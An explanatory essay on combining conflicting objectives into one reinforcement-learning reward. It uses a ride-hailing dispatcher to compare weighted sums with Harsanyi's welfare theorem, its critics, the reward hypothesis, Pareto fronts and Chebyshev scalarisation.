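# Combining conflicting objectives into one reward: weighted sums, their hidden trade-offs and conflicts between fairness principles

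## A ride-hailing reward with three objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score for the result and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. This score, called the reward, is a single number that has to represent everything the system's makers want. They usually want several things that conflict. The operator of a dam, for example, wants electricity, water for farmers and no floods. Somebody has to combine these goals into one number, most often by multiplying a measure of each goal by a fixed weight and adding the results. This weighted sum, known technically as linear scalarisation, is easy to write down. It is much harder to see how much of one goal it gives up for another, and whether the people affected would think the exchange fair.

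*Designing Reward Functions*, a set of slides for a class session in Harvard's undergraduate course CS 1840, has students work through a case of this kind by designing an algorithm for a ride-hailing service. The slides are undated, but they are probably from the ethics session on 6 November 2024 listed in the autumn 2024 schedule of Harvard's *CS/Stat 184(0): Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*.

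The students first compare four objectives the algorithm might pursue on its own: the money paid to the company, the money paid to the driver per hour, the total number of rides per hour, and the total distance travelled per day, which is to be minimised. For each, they discuss whose interests it favours, whose it ignores, what else they would need to know and how it might affect society. The slides don't give answers, but some are easy to guess. Higher prices or a larger commission can raise the company's takings at the expense of riders or drivers. Counting rides gives a short hop the same value as a long trip to hospital. Distance travelled is lowest when there are no rides at all. The conclusion on one slide is "Optimal policy is value-laden!" The students then write and defend a reward of their own.

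They also learn about three principles that ethicists have proposed: improve the lives of the least well-off, maximise the total benefit to society, and aim for equal marginal gain in benefits. The example that follows is an equally weighted combination of money earned for the company, money earned for the drivers and rides provided per hour. The next slide contains only the question "How might this have happened?"

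The slides include no answer, and their text doesn't explain what "this" is. The follow-up question is whether it could happen in the students' own algorithms and how they would prevent it, so presumably something went wrong.

The exercise built on an earlier session that Jenna Donohue wrote for the same course in autumn 2022 and describes in *CS 184*. The schedule in *CS/Stat 184* lists it for 15 November. Her imagined algorithm set prices, and the discussion centred on the political philosopher John Rawls and his priority for the least well off. Students read excerpts from Rawls and two news stories. One reported a judge's ruling that Uber need not provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles in every city, and the other reported that Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charged more in non-white areas. For homework, students chose one concept and argued whether it belonged in a just utility function.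 Donohue later thought it crucial to give students a definite state and action before asking them about rewards, because the conversation otherwise became too abstract.

### What a dispatcher learns from

The state is the information the system has when it decides. For a ride-hailing dispatcher, the Harvard slides list current demand, driver locations, traffic and the current price. An action is something the system can do, here matching a driver with a customer or setting a new price. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each state. If forty people are waiting near a station and twelve drivers are free, the policy determines which driver picks up which customer and at what fare. After each step the system receives a reward, and training changes the policy so that the system receives more reward.

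In dispatching, it matters a good deal that the objective is the reward accumulated over time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) gives a small example from Lyft, the American ride-hailing company. A rider requests a car at 6 pm, when driver B is two minutes away and driver A is three. A dispatcher considering only this rider would send B. A minute later, a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. A must now take the second rider, so the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second would have taken 8.

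The usual way to add up reward over time is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is a driver's fare. A $12 trip that leaves the driver stranded in a quiet suburb, with no fare in the next step, accumulates 12. An $8 trip to the airport followed by a $10 fare accumulates 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, so the cheaper first trip is the better choice. Nobody knows in advance which requests will arrive, so the system aims for the highest G on average.

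In outline, Azagirre and colleagues model each Lyft driver separately, because treating the whole matching system as one learner would have meant choosing among an enormous number of combinations of matches. The state is the driver's place and time, together with nearby supply and demand. The action is to serve a request or stay idle, and the reward is the driver's dollar earnings from the trip, or zero for idling. From these, the dispatcher estimates how much a driver in a given state can expect to earn from then on, and every few seconds it uses the estimates to choose a batch of matches.

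Donohue remarks in her notes that ride-share applications "do not yet use RL". This was already out of date for matching drivers with riders. Lyft had rolled out its algorithm globally in 2021, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports a dispatcher running at full scale in a major international city for DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that an earlier DiDi version had run in more than twenty cities. But the system Donohue imagined set prices, and that use of RL may still have been hypothetical.

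### One number or three

Take one hour as the step. The Harvard example then becomes

R = w₁·C + w₂·D + w₃·N

C is the company's earnings in that hour and D is the drivers' combined earnings, both in dollars. N is the throughput, the number of rides completed in the hour. The designer picks the fixed weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and R is the reward. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain a weight as the amount that one unit of its objective contributes to the total. They make the weights sum to 1, so equal weights would be one third each. Setting all three to 1 is simpler and ranks the policies in the same order. With those weights, if the company earns $2,000 in an hour, the drivers earn $8,000 and the service completes 600 rides, R is 2,000 + 8,000 + 600 = 10,600.

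The sum leaves out distance travelled, the fourth option in the exercise, and replaces driver pay per hour with money earned for the drivers. These two measures of pay can move in opposite directions. When many more drivers log on, their combined earnings may rise while each driver makes less per hour.

Sums of this kind are common in dispatching research. *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) presents an open-source ride-sharing simulator whose default reward is one. The reward adds a fixed amount for each order and an amount that grows with distance and the number of passengers. It subtracts penalties for the expected travel time of new orders and for detours that delay passengers already on their way. Zhao and colleagues present the added amounts as platform revenue and the penalties as passenger satisfaction. They typically penalise a minute of detour more heavily than a minute of expected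 travel time, reasoning that passengers mind uncertain and growing delays more. The reward has no separate term for driver pay, although users can substitute a different reward.

A vector reward instead keeps the objectives separate, so the hour above would yield (2,000, 8,000, 600) rather than 10,600. Each entry accumulates over time just as a single reward does, which gives each policy a list of totals. These lists cannot always be ranked. One policy may do better for the company and another for the drivers, and neither is the better policy without further information about priorities.

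One outcome is still easy to rank above another when it is better on one objective and no worse on the rest. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available outcome beats it in this way, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. Researchers often apply both terms to the policies that produce the outcomes. For example, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the front as the set of non-dominated policies, which are those that no other policy beats in this way.

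The policies can be plotted on a graph with the company's hourly earnings on the horizontal axis and the drivers' on the vertical axis. For simplicity, this example assumes that the size of the company's commission doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so 600 rides bring in $10,000 whatever the commission. A low commission gives the company $1,000 and the drivers $9,000, a medium one gives them $2,000 and $8,000, and a high one gives them $3,000 and $7,000. A fourth policy matches riders to drivers badly, completes only 540 rides, and earns $1,500 for the company and $7,500 for the drivers. It lies below and to the left of the medium commission, which beats it on all three objectives. If these are the only policies available, the three commissions make up the Pareto front. The graph doesn't show which commission is best, and neither does the equally weighted sum, which is 10,600 for all three.

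### Two questions in one exercise

The class exercise mixes two questions worth separating. The first is how to add unlike quantities. Dollars and rides have no common unit, so 2,000 plus 600 is meaningful only after someone decides how many dollars a ride is worth. This question arises even when only one person is affected, such as a driver who owns her cab and wants both a good income and free evenings. The second question is how to share benefits among people, which arises even when the benefits are all money, as when ten drivers split a pool of tips.

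The ride-hailing reward raises both questions at once, and the formula can hide the second. D is a total, so if 400 drivers share the $8,000, R is the same whether they each earn $20 or half of them earn $40 and the other half nothing. Riders appear only through N, which counts their trips but not what they paid or how long they waited. Even an excellent estimate of what a ride is worth in dollars would therefore leave open who should get the benefit.

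The three principles on the slides belong to the second question. The first, taught as maximin in Donohue's module, is to choose the outcome in which the worst-off person is as well off as possible. The second is to choose the outcome with the largest total benefit across everyone. The third is to equalise marginal gains, which could mean that everyone's benefit rises by the same amount or that the last unit given to each person does each the same good. All three need a list of people and some measure of how well off each of them is, and C, D and N provide neither. However, the next question on the slide is whether "some of the reward designs we looked at" are incompatible or can be combined. That question is about rewards, and answering it would not settle whether the principles themselves conflict.

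Researchers disagree about how a designer should handle several objectives, and some would add them all up. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. The lecture slides of McGill's *Reward 2022* (2022) set it beside a bolder 2021 claim by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. Silver and his colleagues include "weighted combinations of objectives" among the things one number can represent.

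*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to the four, criticizes that last phrase and argues for keeping objectives separate. The disagreement is old. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on the same dispute, recounts that after a 2015 talk on learning with several objectives, Sutton told the speakers that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Hayes and colleagues side with the speakers. In many cases, they would have the system find a set of good policies and then let the people responsible choose among them.

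A third approach bases at least part of the decision on a fairness principle. *RideSkill* (2026) describes a ride-sharing system in which the user supplies the platform's objective as a reward. An optional rule compares each driver's income so far with the fleet average and adjusts the matching scores in favour of those who have earned less. *HCRide* (2025) builds fairness into the reward itself and applies it to passengers rather than drivers, both between regions of a city and within them. During training, the average waiting times of different regions became more similar.

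## The case for a single weighted sum

The most influential argument for a weighted sum comes from welfare economics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a planner, meaning anyone who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group, such as a city regulator or the designer of a dispatcher. He proved that a planner who handles risk consistently, and who is indifferent whenever everyone affected is indifferent, must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

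Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from Abram Bergson's proposal that social welfare could be any function that fitted a person's own values. The only widely accepted restriction was that welfare should rise with each person's utility, so a planner could multiply utilities together, add their square roots or add the utilities themselves. Under Harsanyi's assumptions about risk, the planner can only add utilities, with a weight for each person.

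### How Harsanyi's theorem works

Utility in this theorem measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome, judged by the gambles that person would accept. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had worked out the method in the 1940s. For example, a driver named Ana has no fares on her worst possible evening and a full schedule of airport trips on her best, and we set the utilities of these evenings at 0 and 1. If she is indifferent between an ordinary evening for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best evening and a 40% chance of the worst, the ordinary evening has a utility of 0.6. If her preferences also obey a few consistency rules, called the axioms of expected-utility theory, she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

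Harsanyi's use of gambles to study social welfare was unusual. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem dealt with rankings of alternatives that involved no explicit risk, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe Harsanyi as going against the prevailing approach.

His theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the expected-utility axioms. So do the planner's. And if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is indifferent too. The conclusion, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives, is that the planner's utility is

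W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

A case with two drivers shows why. Ana and Ben can each have a good evening, with a utility of 1, or a bad one, with a utility of 0. One coin toss decides which of them has the good evening. Another decides whether both have a good evening or neither does. Each driver has an expected utility of ½ under either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses and the planner must be indifferent as well. Since the planner also ranks gambles by average utility,

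½W(only Ana) + ½W(only Ben) = ½W(both) + ½W(neither)

If we set W(neither) to 0 and double each side, the value of a good evening for both equals the value of one for Ana plus the value of one for Ben.

In-between cases work the same way. Suppose an evening gives Ana a utility of 0.6 and Ben 0.3. Both would be indifferent between that evening and a gamble with a 60% chance of "only Ana", a 30% chance of "only Ben" and a 10% chance of "neither". The planner must then be indifferent too, so the evening is worth 0.6 × W(only Ana) + 0.3 × W(only Ben). Those two values of W are the weights. They could still be negative, and Harsanyi noted that ruling this out takes one more postulate. It is enough to require that the planner prefer one gamble to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody opposes it.

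The example also shows where an egalitarian would object. The first toss always leaves one driver well off and the other badly off, while the second always leaves them equal. A planner who cares about equality for its own sake might prefer the second, and would then have to reject the premise about indifference. The usual defence of the premise is that neither driver shares this preference, so it is unclear whom it serves. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post that applies the theorem to an AI's goals, goes further and recommends giving up the wish for an equality term, on the grounds that intuitions about sharing out goodness are not a reliable guide to sharing out utility.

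### Does the sum measure well-being?

That defence depends on the difference between utility and goodness, which the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also used to criticise Harsanyi. They accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that the planner adds up utilities derived from preferences among gambles, but denied that this amounts to utilitarianism, which adds up well-being.

Suppose well-being has its own scale from 0 to 100, and each driver's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ana a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, while another gives them 49 each. The first policy has the higher total well-being, 100 against 98. But the second has the higher total utility, 14 against 10, so a planner who weights the drivers equally chooses it. This planner satisfies Harsanyi's theorem and still gives up some total well-being to help the worse-off driver.

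Harsanyi replied that if planners ought to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks he missed Sen's point but had good reason to miss it. She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can agree which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly vague before the 1940s. People could often say which of two lives was better for someone, but they had no definite meaning for "twice as much better". If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale that comes from gambles, provided he said he was choosing it.

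This seems a fair defence of Harsanyi's right to call himself a utilitarian. It helps a designer less, because the designer still has to decide which numbers to collect. The theorem covers utilities inferred from gambles, and a survey of drivers' satisfaction might produce quite different numbers.

Weymark and others also objected that the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and on this point Greaves agrees with them. The choice of 0 and 1 for Ana's worst and best evenings was arbitrary. If her scale ran from 0 to 2 instead, halving her weight would keep every decision the same. So equal weights mean nothing until someone decides how a unit on Ana's scale compares with a unit on Ben's. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that his postulates didn't determine the relative weights, and that further postulates could do so only as far as people's utilities can be compared objectively.

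Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer, who chooses between policies without knowing which member of society he or she will be, and has an equal chance of being each. Becoming Ana means taking on her tastes as well as her circumstances. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's conclusion that the observer's expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities. With a fixed number of people, the average ranks policies exactly as the unweighted sum does. (John Rawls began with a similar choice made in ignorance and arrived at maximin.) But the observer has to compare being Ana with being Ben on one scale, so somebody still has to put their utilities in the same units.

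### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged a different premise, that the planner must obey the expected-utility axioms. In his example, two people want a good that cannot be divided. Segal's *Randomization and fairness* uses a kidney as the good. The person who receives it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, so the sum is 1 whoever gets it. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of ½, and the sum is again 1. Under Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights, the toss is therefore no better than giving the kidney to the first person. Many people think the toss is better because it gives the second person a chance.

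A dispatcher could face the same choice when two wheelchair users with equal needs request a ride and only one accessible car is free. If the system always breaks the tie in favour of the lower account number, no term in the weighted sum penalises this.

Harsanyi defended his position in a 1975 paper, asking in its title whether welfare economists have a "special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought they don't. On his view, a planner has to obey the same axioms as someone choosing for herself, so if it is equally good to give the car to either rider, choosing between them at random can't be better. A defender can add that coin tosses often have useful effects, such as preventing favouritism or reducing the loser's resentment. Those effects change people's utilities, so the sum can already include them.

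The philosopher John Broome accepted that the toss is fairer and argued that the theorem can accommodate it. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, his principle is that equally strong claims should be treated equally. When the good can't be divided, a lottery at least gives each person an equal chance. Broome counts unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it, so losing a fair toss is a different outcome from losing without one. If the loser has a utility of 0.2 after a fair toss and 0 without one, the sum is 1.2 however the coin lands, compared with 1 without a toss, and the planner can prefer the toss without violating any axiom.

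Broome's reply is the more convincing of the two because it explains why the toss seems better. But if a planner can redescribe outcomes whenever the axioms lead to an unwelcome conclusion, the axioms rule out very little. To apply the reply to the dispatcher, the designer would also have to record how each tie was broken and decide what a fair chance is worth, because a reward based only on completed trips gives the same score whether the system tossed a coin or used account numbers.

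### Adding people's utilities and adding dollars to rides

Each term in Harsanyi's sum represents one person's utility. The terms in the ride-hailing reward are company earnings (C), the drivers' combined earnings (D) and the number of rides (N). None of these is an individual's utility, so his theorem doesn't support adding them.

Getting from his sum to this reward would require strong assumptions about everyone involved. An extra dollar would have to do the same weighted good for every driver, no matter how much they already earned. A completed ride would have to be worth the same to every rider, regardless of the price or the wait. The company's earnings would have to represent the interests of its owners and staff.

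In the earlier example, 400 drivers share $8,000, either equally or with half of them earning nothing. If each driver's utility is the square root of their pay, the utilities add up to about 1,789 under the equal split and 1,265 under the unequal one. Harsanyi's planner, who weights the drivers equally, therefore rates the equal split much higher, although the reward is the same for both.

A designer could rebuild the proof with objectives in place of people. The mathematics still works: if the planner obeys the axioms and is indifferent between any two gambles with the same average C, D and N, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of C, D and N. But the premise about indifference is much harder to accept than Harsanyi's. A service that completes 600 rides every hour has the same average as one that completes 1,200 in half its hours and none in the rest. If average earnings also match,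 the planner must be indifferent between them, although the second service regularly strands everyone who needs a ride. Harsanyi could justify indifference by saying that nobody affected had a preference, but many riders would have one here.

### What the reward hypothesis adds

Computer scientists have a separate argument for a single number. It starts with a system's goals, relies on Sutton's reward hypothesis and needs no theory of welfare. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are right in *Reward is enough* that a reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, since a weighted sum is a number. This doesn't show that the system's makers want a weighted sum, which *Scalar reward is not enough* disputes.

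Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 before the end of the game. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately. AlphaZero learned to balance competing aims, such as influence and territory, without anyone assigning them weights, because both were means of winning. Similarly, some dispatching goals, such as short pickups and few cancellations, may matter mainly because they keep riders using the service. But driver pay and company profit don't serve one agreed end, so a designer can't leave the system to find the right balance between them.

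Silver and colleagues also argue that a method for one special class of problems, such as those with several objectives, usually doesn't carry over to others, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover the special cases. This is a reason to work on reward maximisation, but somebody still has to turn the several objectives into one reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out exactly when a goal can be expressed as a single reward. It describes a goal as preferences over histories, which are records of what the system observed and did. For a dispatcher, one history might be the full log of an evening's requests, matches and fares. Because demand is uncertain, choosing a policy means choosing a gamble over such logs. The preferences must satisfy five axioms, the first four of which are the usual ones from expected-utility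 theory.

Completeness requires the operator to compare any two gambles. If one policy earns the company $1,000 more and the drivers $1,000 less, she can prefer either policy or be indifferent, but she can't call them incomparable.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If someone likes a low commission at least as much as a medium one, and the medium one at least as much as a high one, they must like the low one at least as much as the high one.

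Under the independence axiom, adding the same risk to two options doesn't change which one she prefers. Suppose she prefers an evening with higher driver pay to an evening with more rides. If there is a 30% chance that a snowstorm will shut down the city whichever she chooses, she must still prefer a 70% chance of the evening with higher pay to a 70% chance of the evening with more rides. Diamond used his coin toss example to argue against this axiom.

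Continuity requires a break-even point. Suppose the best outcome is an unusually profitable evening, the middle one is an ordinary evening and the worst is an evening with a fatal crash. She must consider some gamble between the profitable evening and the crash exactly as good as the ordinary evening. Anyone who would refuse any additional risk of a crash, no matter how much money was offered, rejects this axiom.

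These four axioms already give every history a utility, so the reward for each step could be the amount by which it changes that utility. But that reward might depend on the entire history. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible.

The axiom is easiest to follow without discounting (γ = 1). Suppose Ana may get a $60 airport trip, and her evening may be busy, worth $200, or slow, worth $80. One coin toss gives her either the airport trip followed by the busy evening, or the slow evening alone. A second gives her either the airport trip followed by the slow evening, or the busy evening alone. She earns $260 or $80 under the first toss and $140 or $200 under the second. Both tosses give her the same chance of an airport trip and the same chance of a busy evening, so the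 axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. When γ is below 1, the axiom adjusts the odds so that delaying both evenings by a step multiplies the difference in value between them by γ.

An operator who wants drivers to have steady incomes would prefer the second toss and violate the axiom. Bowling and colleagues point out that enlarging the state can deal with a similar case involving risk. Here the designer could add Ana's earnings so far to the state and make a fare count for more when she has earned little. RideSkill's optional rule for favouring low-income drivers needs the same kind of running total.

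Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward and discount factor reproduce them. The value of a history is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where t is the first step, h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for t. Applying the formula to one step after another gives the familiar discounted total of rewards, except that the discount can vary with the step. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes nothing, but otherwise the preferences fix the reward completely. The paper also includes an efficient algorithm for constructing it. The result holds when the preferences belong to a designer who sees more than the system does, as when a ride-hailing company reads complaints that never reach its dispatcher.

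The theorem is about a single reward, which need not be a weighted sum of the objectives. For example, a reward of √C + √D each hour is a single number and satisfies the axioms, but it isn't a weighted sum of the company's dollars and the drivers' dollars. The proof also takes the preferences as given, and doesn't show that an operator should obey the axioms or whose preferences she should consult.

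Ordinary regulations can break them. Imagine a city that wants as much revenue as possible from its ride service, provided that the average wait is no more than 10 minutes. Policy A earns $9,000 an hour with a 9-minute wait. Policy B earns $10,000 with a 12-minute wait. The city prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now combine each with an even chance of policy C, which earns $8,000 with a 6-minute wait:

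| Option | Average revenue per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | 9 minutes |
| B | $10,000 | 12 minutes |
| Even chance of A or C | $8,500 | 7.5 minutes |
| Even chance of B or C | $9,000 | 9 minutes |

Both combinations meet the limit, so the city now prefers the one with B. This violates independence, because a possibility common to both combinations has reversed the city's preference. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to argue that constrained objectives can violate independence and continuity. They conclude that constrained objectives and rewards with several entries must violate at least one axiom to express anything a single reward cannot.

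A defender of the axioms could advise the city to replace its limit with a penalty for each minute of waiting. That would restore consistency, but the city may actually want the limit, perhaps because residents can understand and enforce it. The theorem doesn't show that the city is wrong to want it.

### The practical case for one number

Another, simpler reason to use one number is that most existing methods need it. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, note that most reinforcement learning algorithms require a Markov reward. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. A single Markov reward cannot express some tasks, but a designer who abandons it may lose the tools for training the system.

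One number also makes results easier to compare and check. If two teams build dispatchers for the same city, the operator can test both on the same requests and see which earns more reward. With a weighted sum, an auditor who has the hourly figures for C, D and N can recalculate R and confirm that the company used the weights it announced. The auditor still needs the separate figures, because a gain to the company can hide a loss to drivers in the total.

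A more ambitious argument is that anyone who chooses consistently is already using exchange rates between objectives. Suppose a regulator approves a policy that each hour costs drivers $500 in pay and adds 100 rides, then rejects one that costs them $700 for the same gain. She has valued a ride at between $5 and $7 of driver pay, even if she never wrote down a weight. Putting the weight in the formula lets other people challenge it.

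Using different rates in different places can also be wasteful. Suppose a company gives up $7 of revenue for each extra ride in the north of a city but won't give up $3 for one in the south. If it provided 100 fewer rides in the north and 100 more in the south, it would recover $700 and give up $300. It would provide the same number of rides and have $400 more revenue.

People's actual choices are often less consistent than the theory requires. Harsanyi allowed planners to use the preferences people would have with perfect information and careful reasoning, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from the mistakes made in pursuing them. Both approaches protect the theory, but they make exchange rates harder to infer from behaviour, because an observer first has to decide which choices were mistakes.

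Even a consistent regulator may not trade driver pay for rides at a fixed rate. She might give up $7 of driver pay for another ride when the service completes only 200 an hour, but only $1 when it completes 900. A single reward could still fit her preferences, but a sum with constant weights would match them only over a small range. The company in the divided city might also have a good reason for its two rates. If the north has no night buses, a ride there may matter more than a ride in the south, and N would have to be split into two counts, each with its own weight.

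## The case for keeping objectives separate

If fixed weights fit an operator's priorities only over a small range, one remedy is to keep the objectives separate for longer. Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors argue for this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (a scalar is a single number), their reply to Silver and his colleagues. They say that some good outcomes can't be reached with any weighted sum, that a system trained on one number can't readily adapt when priorities change, and that a mistake in that number is more likely to cause dangerous behaviour.

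Vamplew and colleagues also dispute the claim that maximising a single reward is the general problem and having several objectives is a special case. A single reward is a vector reward with one entry, so methods built for vectors also work on single rewards, while the reverse doesn't hold. This is correct, but a system with a vector reward still needs a rule for choosing between lists of totals. They accept this and call the rule a utility function, which here means a function that scores the whole list. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to combine the objectives and whether addition is the right way to combine them.

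### An outcome that no weights can reach

Suppose a ride-hailing company has three policies for an evening. Policy A earns the drivers $10,000 and the company nothing, B earns the company $10,000 and the drivers nothing, and C earns each $4,000. In thousands of dollars, with the drivers' earnings first, the outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

C is Pareto-optimal, because A is worse than C for the company and B is worse than C for the drivers. Let w be the weight on driver pay and 1 − w the weight on company revenue. A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 whatever w is. A's and B's scores always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and no value of w gives C the highest score.

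| Policy | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 | Smaller of the two amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| B (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On a graph, maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler, held at an angle set by the weights, from the top right towards the origin until it touches a policy. C lies below the straight line from A to B, so the ruler always touches A or B first. A front with a dent like this is non-convex. If C earned (6, 6) instead, it would lie beyond the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

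Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained geometrically this limit, which engineers already knew from experience. They also explained a problem that arises even when the front has no dent. A weight determines the slope of the front at the point it selects, and the slope may change quickly along one stretch and hardly at all along another. An operator who tries w = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on may therefore get almost the same policy several times and then a very different one.

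A different formula does select C. If the operator maximises the smaller of the two amounts, A and B score 0 and C scores 4. Chebyshev scalarisation is a more flexible version of this idea. It starts from an ideal point made up of the best available value of each objective, here (10, 10), and measures how far each policy falls short of it:

score = the larger of w(10 − driver pay) and (1 − w)(10 − company revenue)

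The system picks the option with the lowest score. With equal weights, C scores 3, while A and B each score 5 because each falls short by 10 on one objective. The system picks C for any w between 0.375 and 0.625 and picks A or B outside that range, so the operator can still favour one side.

According to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), varying the Chebyshev weights can reach every part of the front, including its dents. It can also produce a policy that has the same Chebyshev score as a better one but is worse on one objective, so the operator has to check for ties. The formula is also harder to train with, because most modern systems learn by following the slope of their score, and the Chebyshev score has a kink wherever the larger shortfall switches from one objective to the other. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective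 Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless builds Chebyshev weights into an actor-critic method, a common design in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

Formulas of this kind also have to apply to totals, which is awkward for a system that receives a reward at every step. If the drivers alone earn 10 in the first hour and the company alone earns 10 in the second, the smaller amount is 0 in each hour but 10 over both hours. A dispatcher rewarded each hour with the smaller amount would get nothing, even though both sides earned the same overall. To learn the right behaviour, it needs each side's earnings so far as an input.

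### Mixing policies at random

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the company should toss a coin each evening to choose between A and B. This averages (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. If coin tosses are allowed, C isn't on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum should not select it.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this reply. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions, and policies that can choose actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The average total rewards that such policies can achieve form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal outcome has the highest score, or ties for it, under some set of weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular in shape and that weighted sums therefore missed part of the Pareto front.

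However, a tie for the highest score is not much use to an operator who wants (5, 5). At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two score 5, so the system may return any of them. At w = 0.51, it returns A. Lu and colleagues identify this as one reason weighted sums do badly in practice. Another is that most algorithms favour deterministic policies, which rules out almost the whole front.

Their solution is to add a small bonus for unpredictable choices, measured by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With a bonus of strength 1 in our example, w = 0.5 produces an even mixture of A and B. Moving to w = 0.51 raises the share of A to about 55%, for an average of (5.5, 4.5) instead of (10, 0). Lu and colleagues got better and steadier results in four simulated robot tasks this way than with earlier weighted-sum algorithms. The bonus has to stay small because a large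 one makes the system randomise at the expense of the objectives. When they varied its strength on one robot, the strongest setting lowered final performance.

The critic replies that nobody receives the average. Under the coin toss, a driver earns nothing on half her evenings. If her utility is the square root of her side's pay, C gives her a utility of 2 and the coin toss gives her 1.58 on average, so she prefers C. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this concern by extending Pareto-optimality from average returns to the whole distribution of returns. This lets an operator prefer a steady result to a riskier one with a better average.

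The strength of the rejoinder depends on how often the company tosses the coin. If the dispatcher switches between A and B every few minutes, the result on nearly every evening is close to (5, 5), and C is worse. But if a city tosses a coin once and signs a five-year contract on the result, the losing side gets the worse outcome for all five years, and the average does not compensate it.

The rejoinder is also an objection to averaging dollars, and a single number can address it. If a planner adds the square root of driver pay to the square root of company revenue, C scores 4, while A, B and the coin toss each score 3.16, so C wins. But as with the Chebyshev formula, the planner must apply the square roots to the evening's totals, so the system needs a record of earnings so far.

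### What learning systems found

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested several methods on Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine searches a small grid. More distant treasures are worth more, but every step subtracts a point. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal outcomes along a concave front, so the eight between the two ends lie below the straight line joining them.

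Two of the methods were forms of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each state. One combined the two objectives with a weighted sum and the other with the Chebyshev formula. Shah and Jeewa trained each with 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights. It tracks several non-dominated outcomes at once, so it learns many policies in a single run. The results are averages over 10 repetitions, each with a different random seed.

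| Method | Optimal outcomes found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Complete front | 10 | 801.84 |

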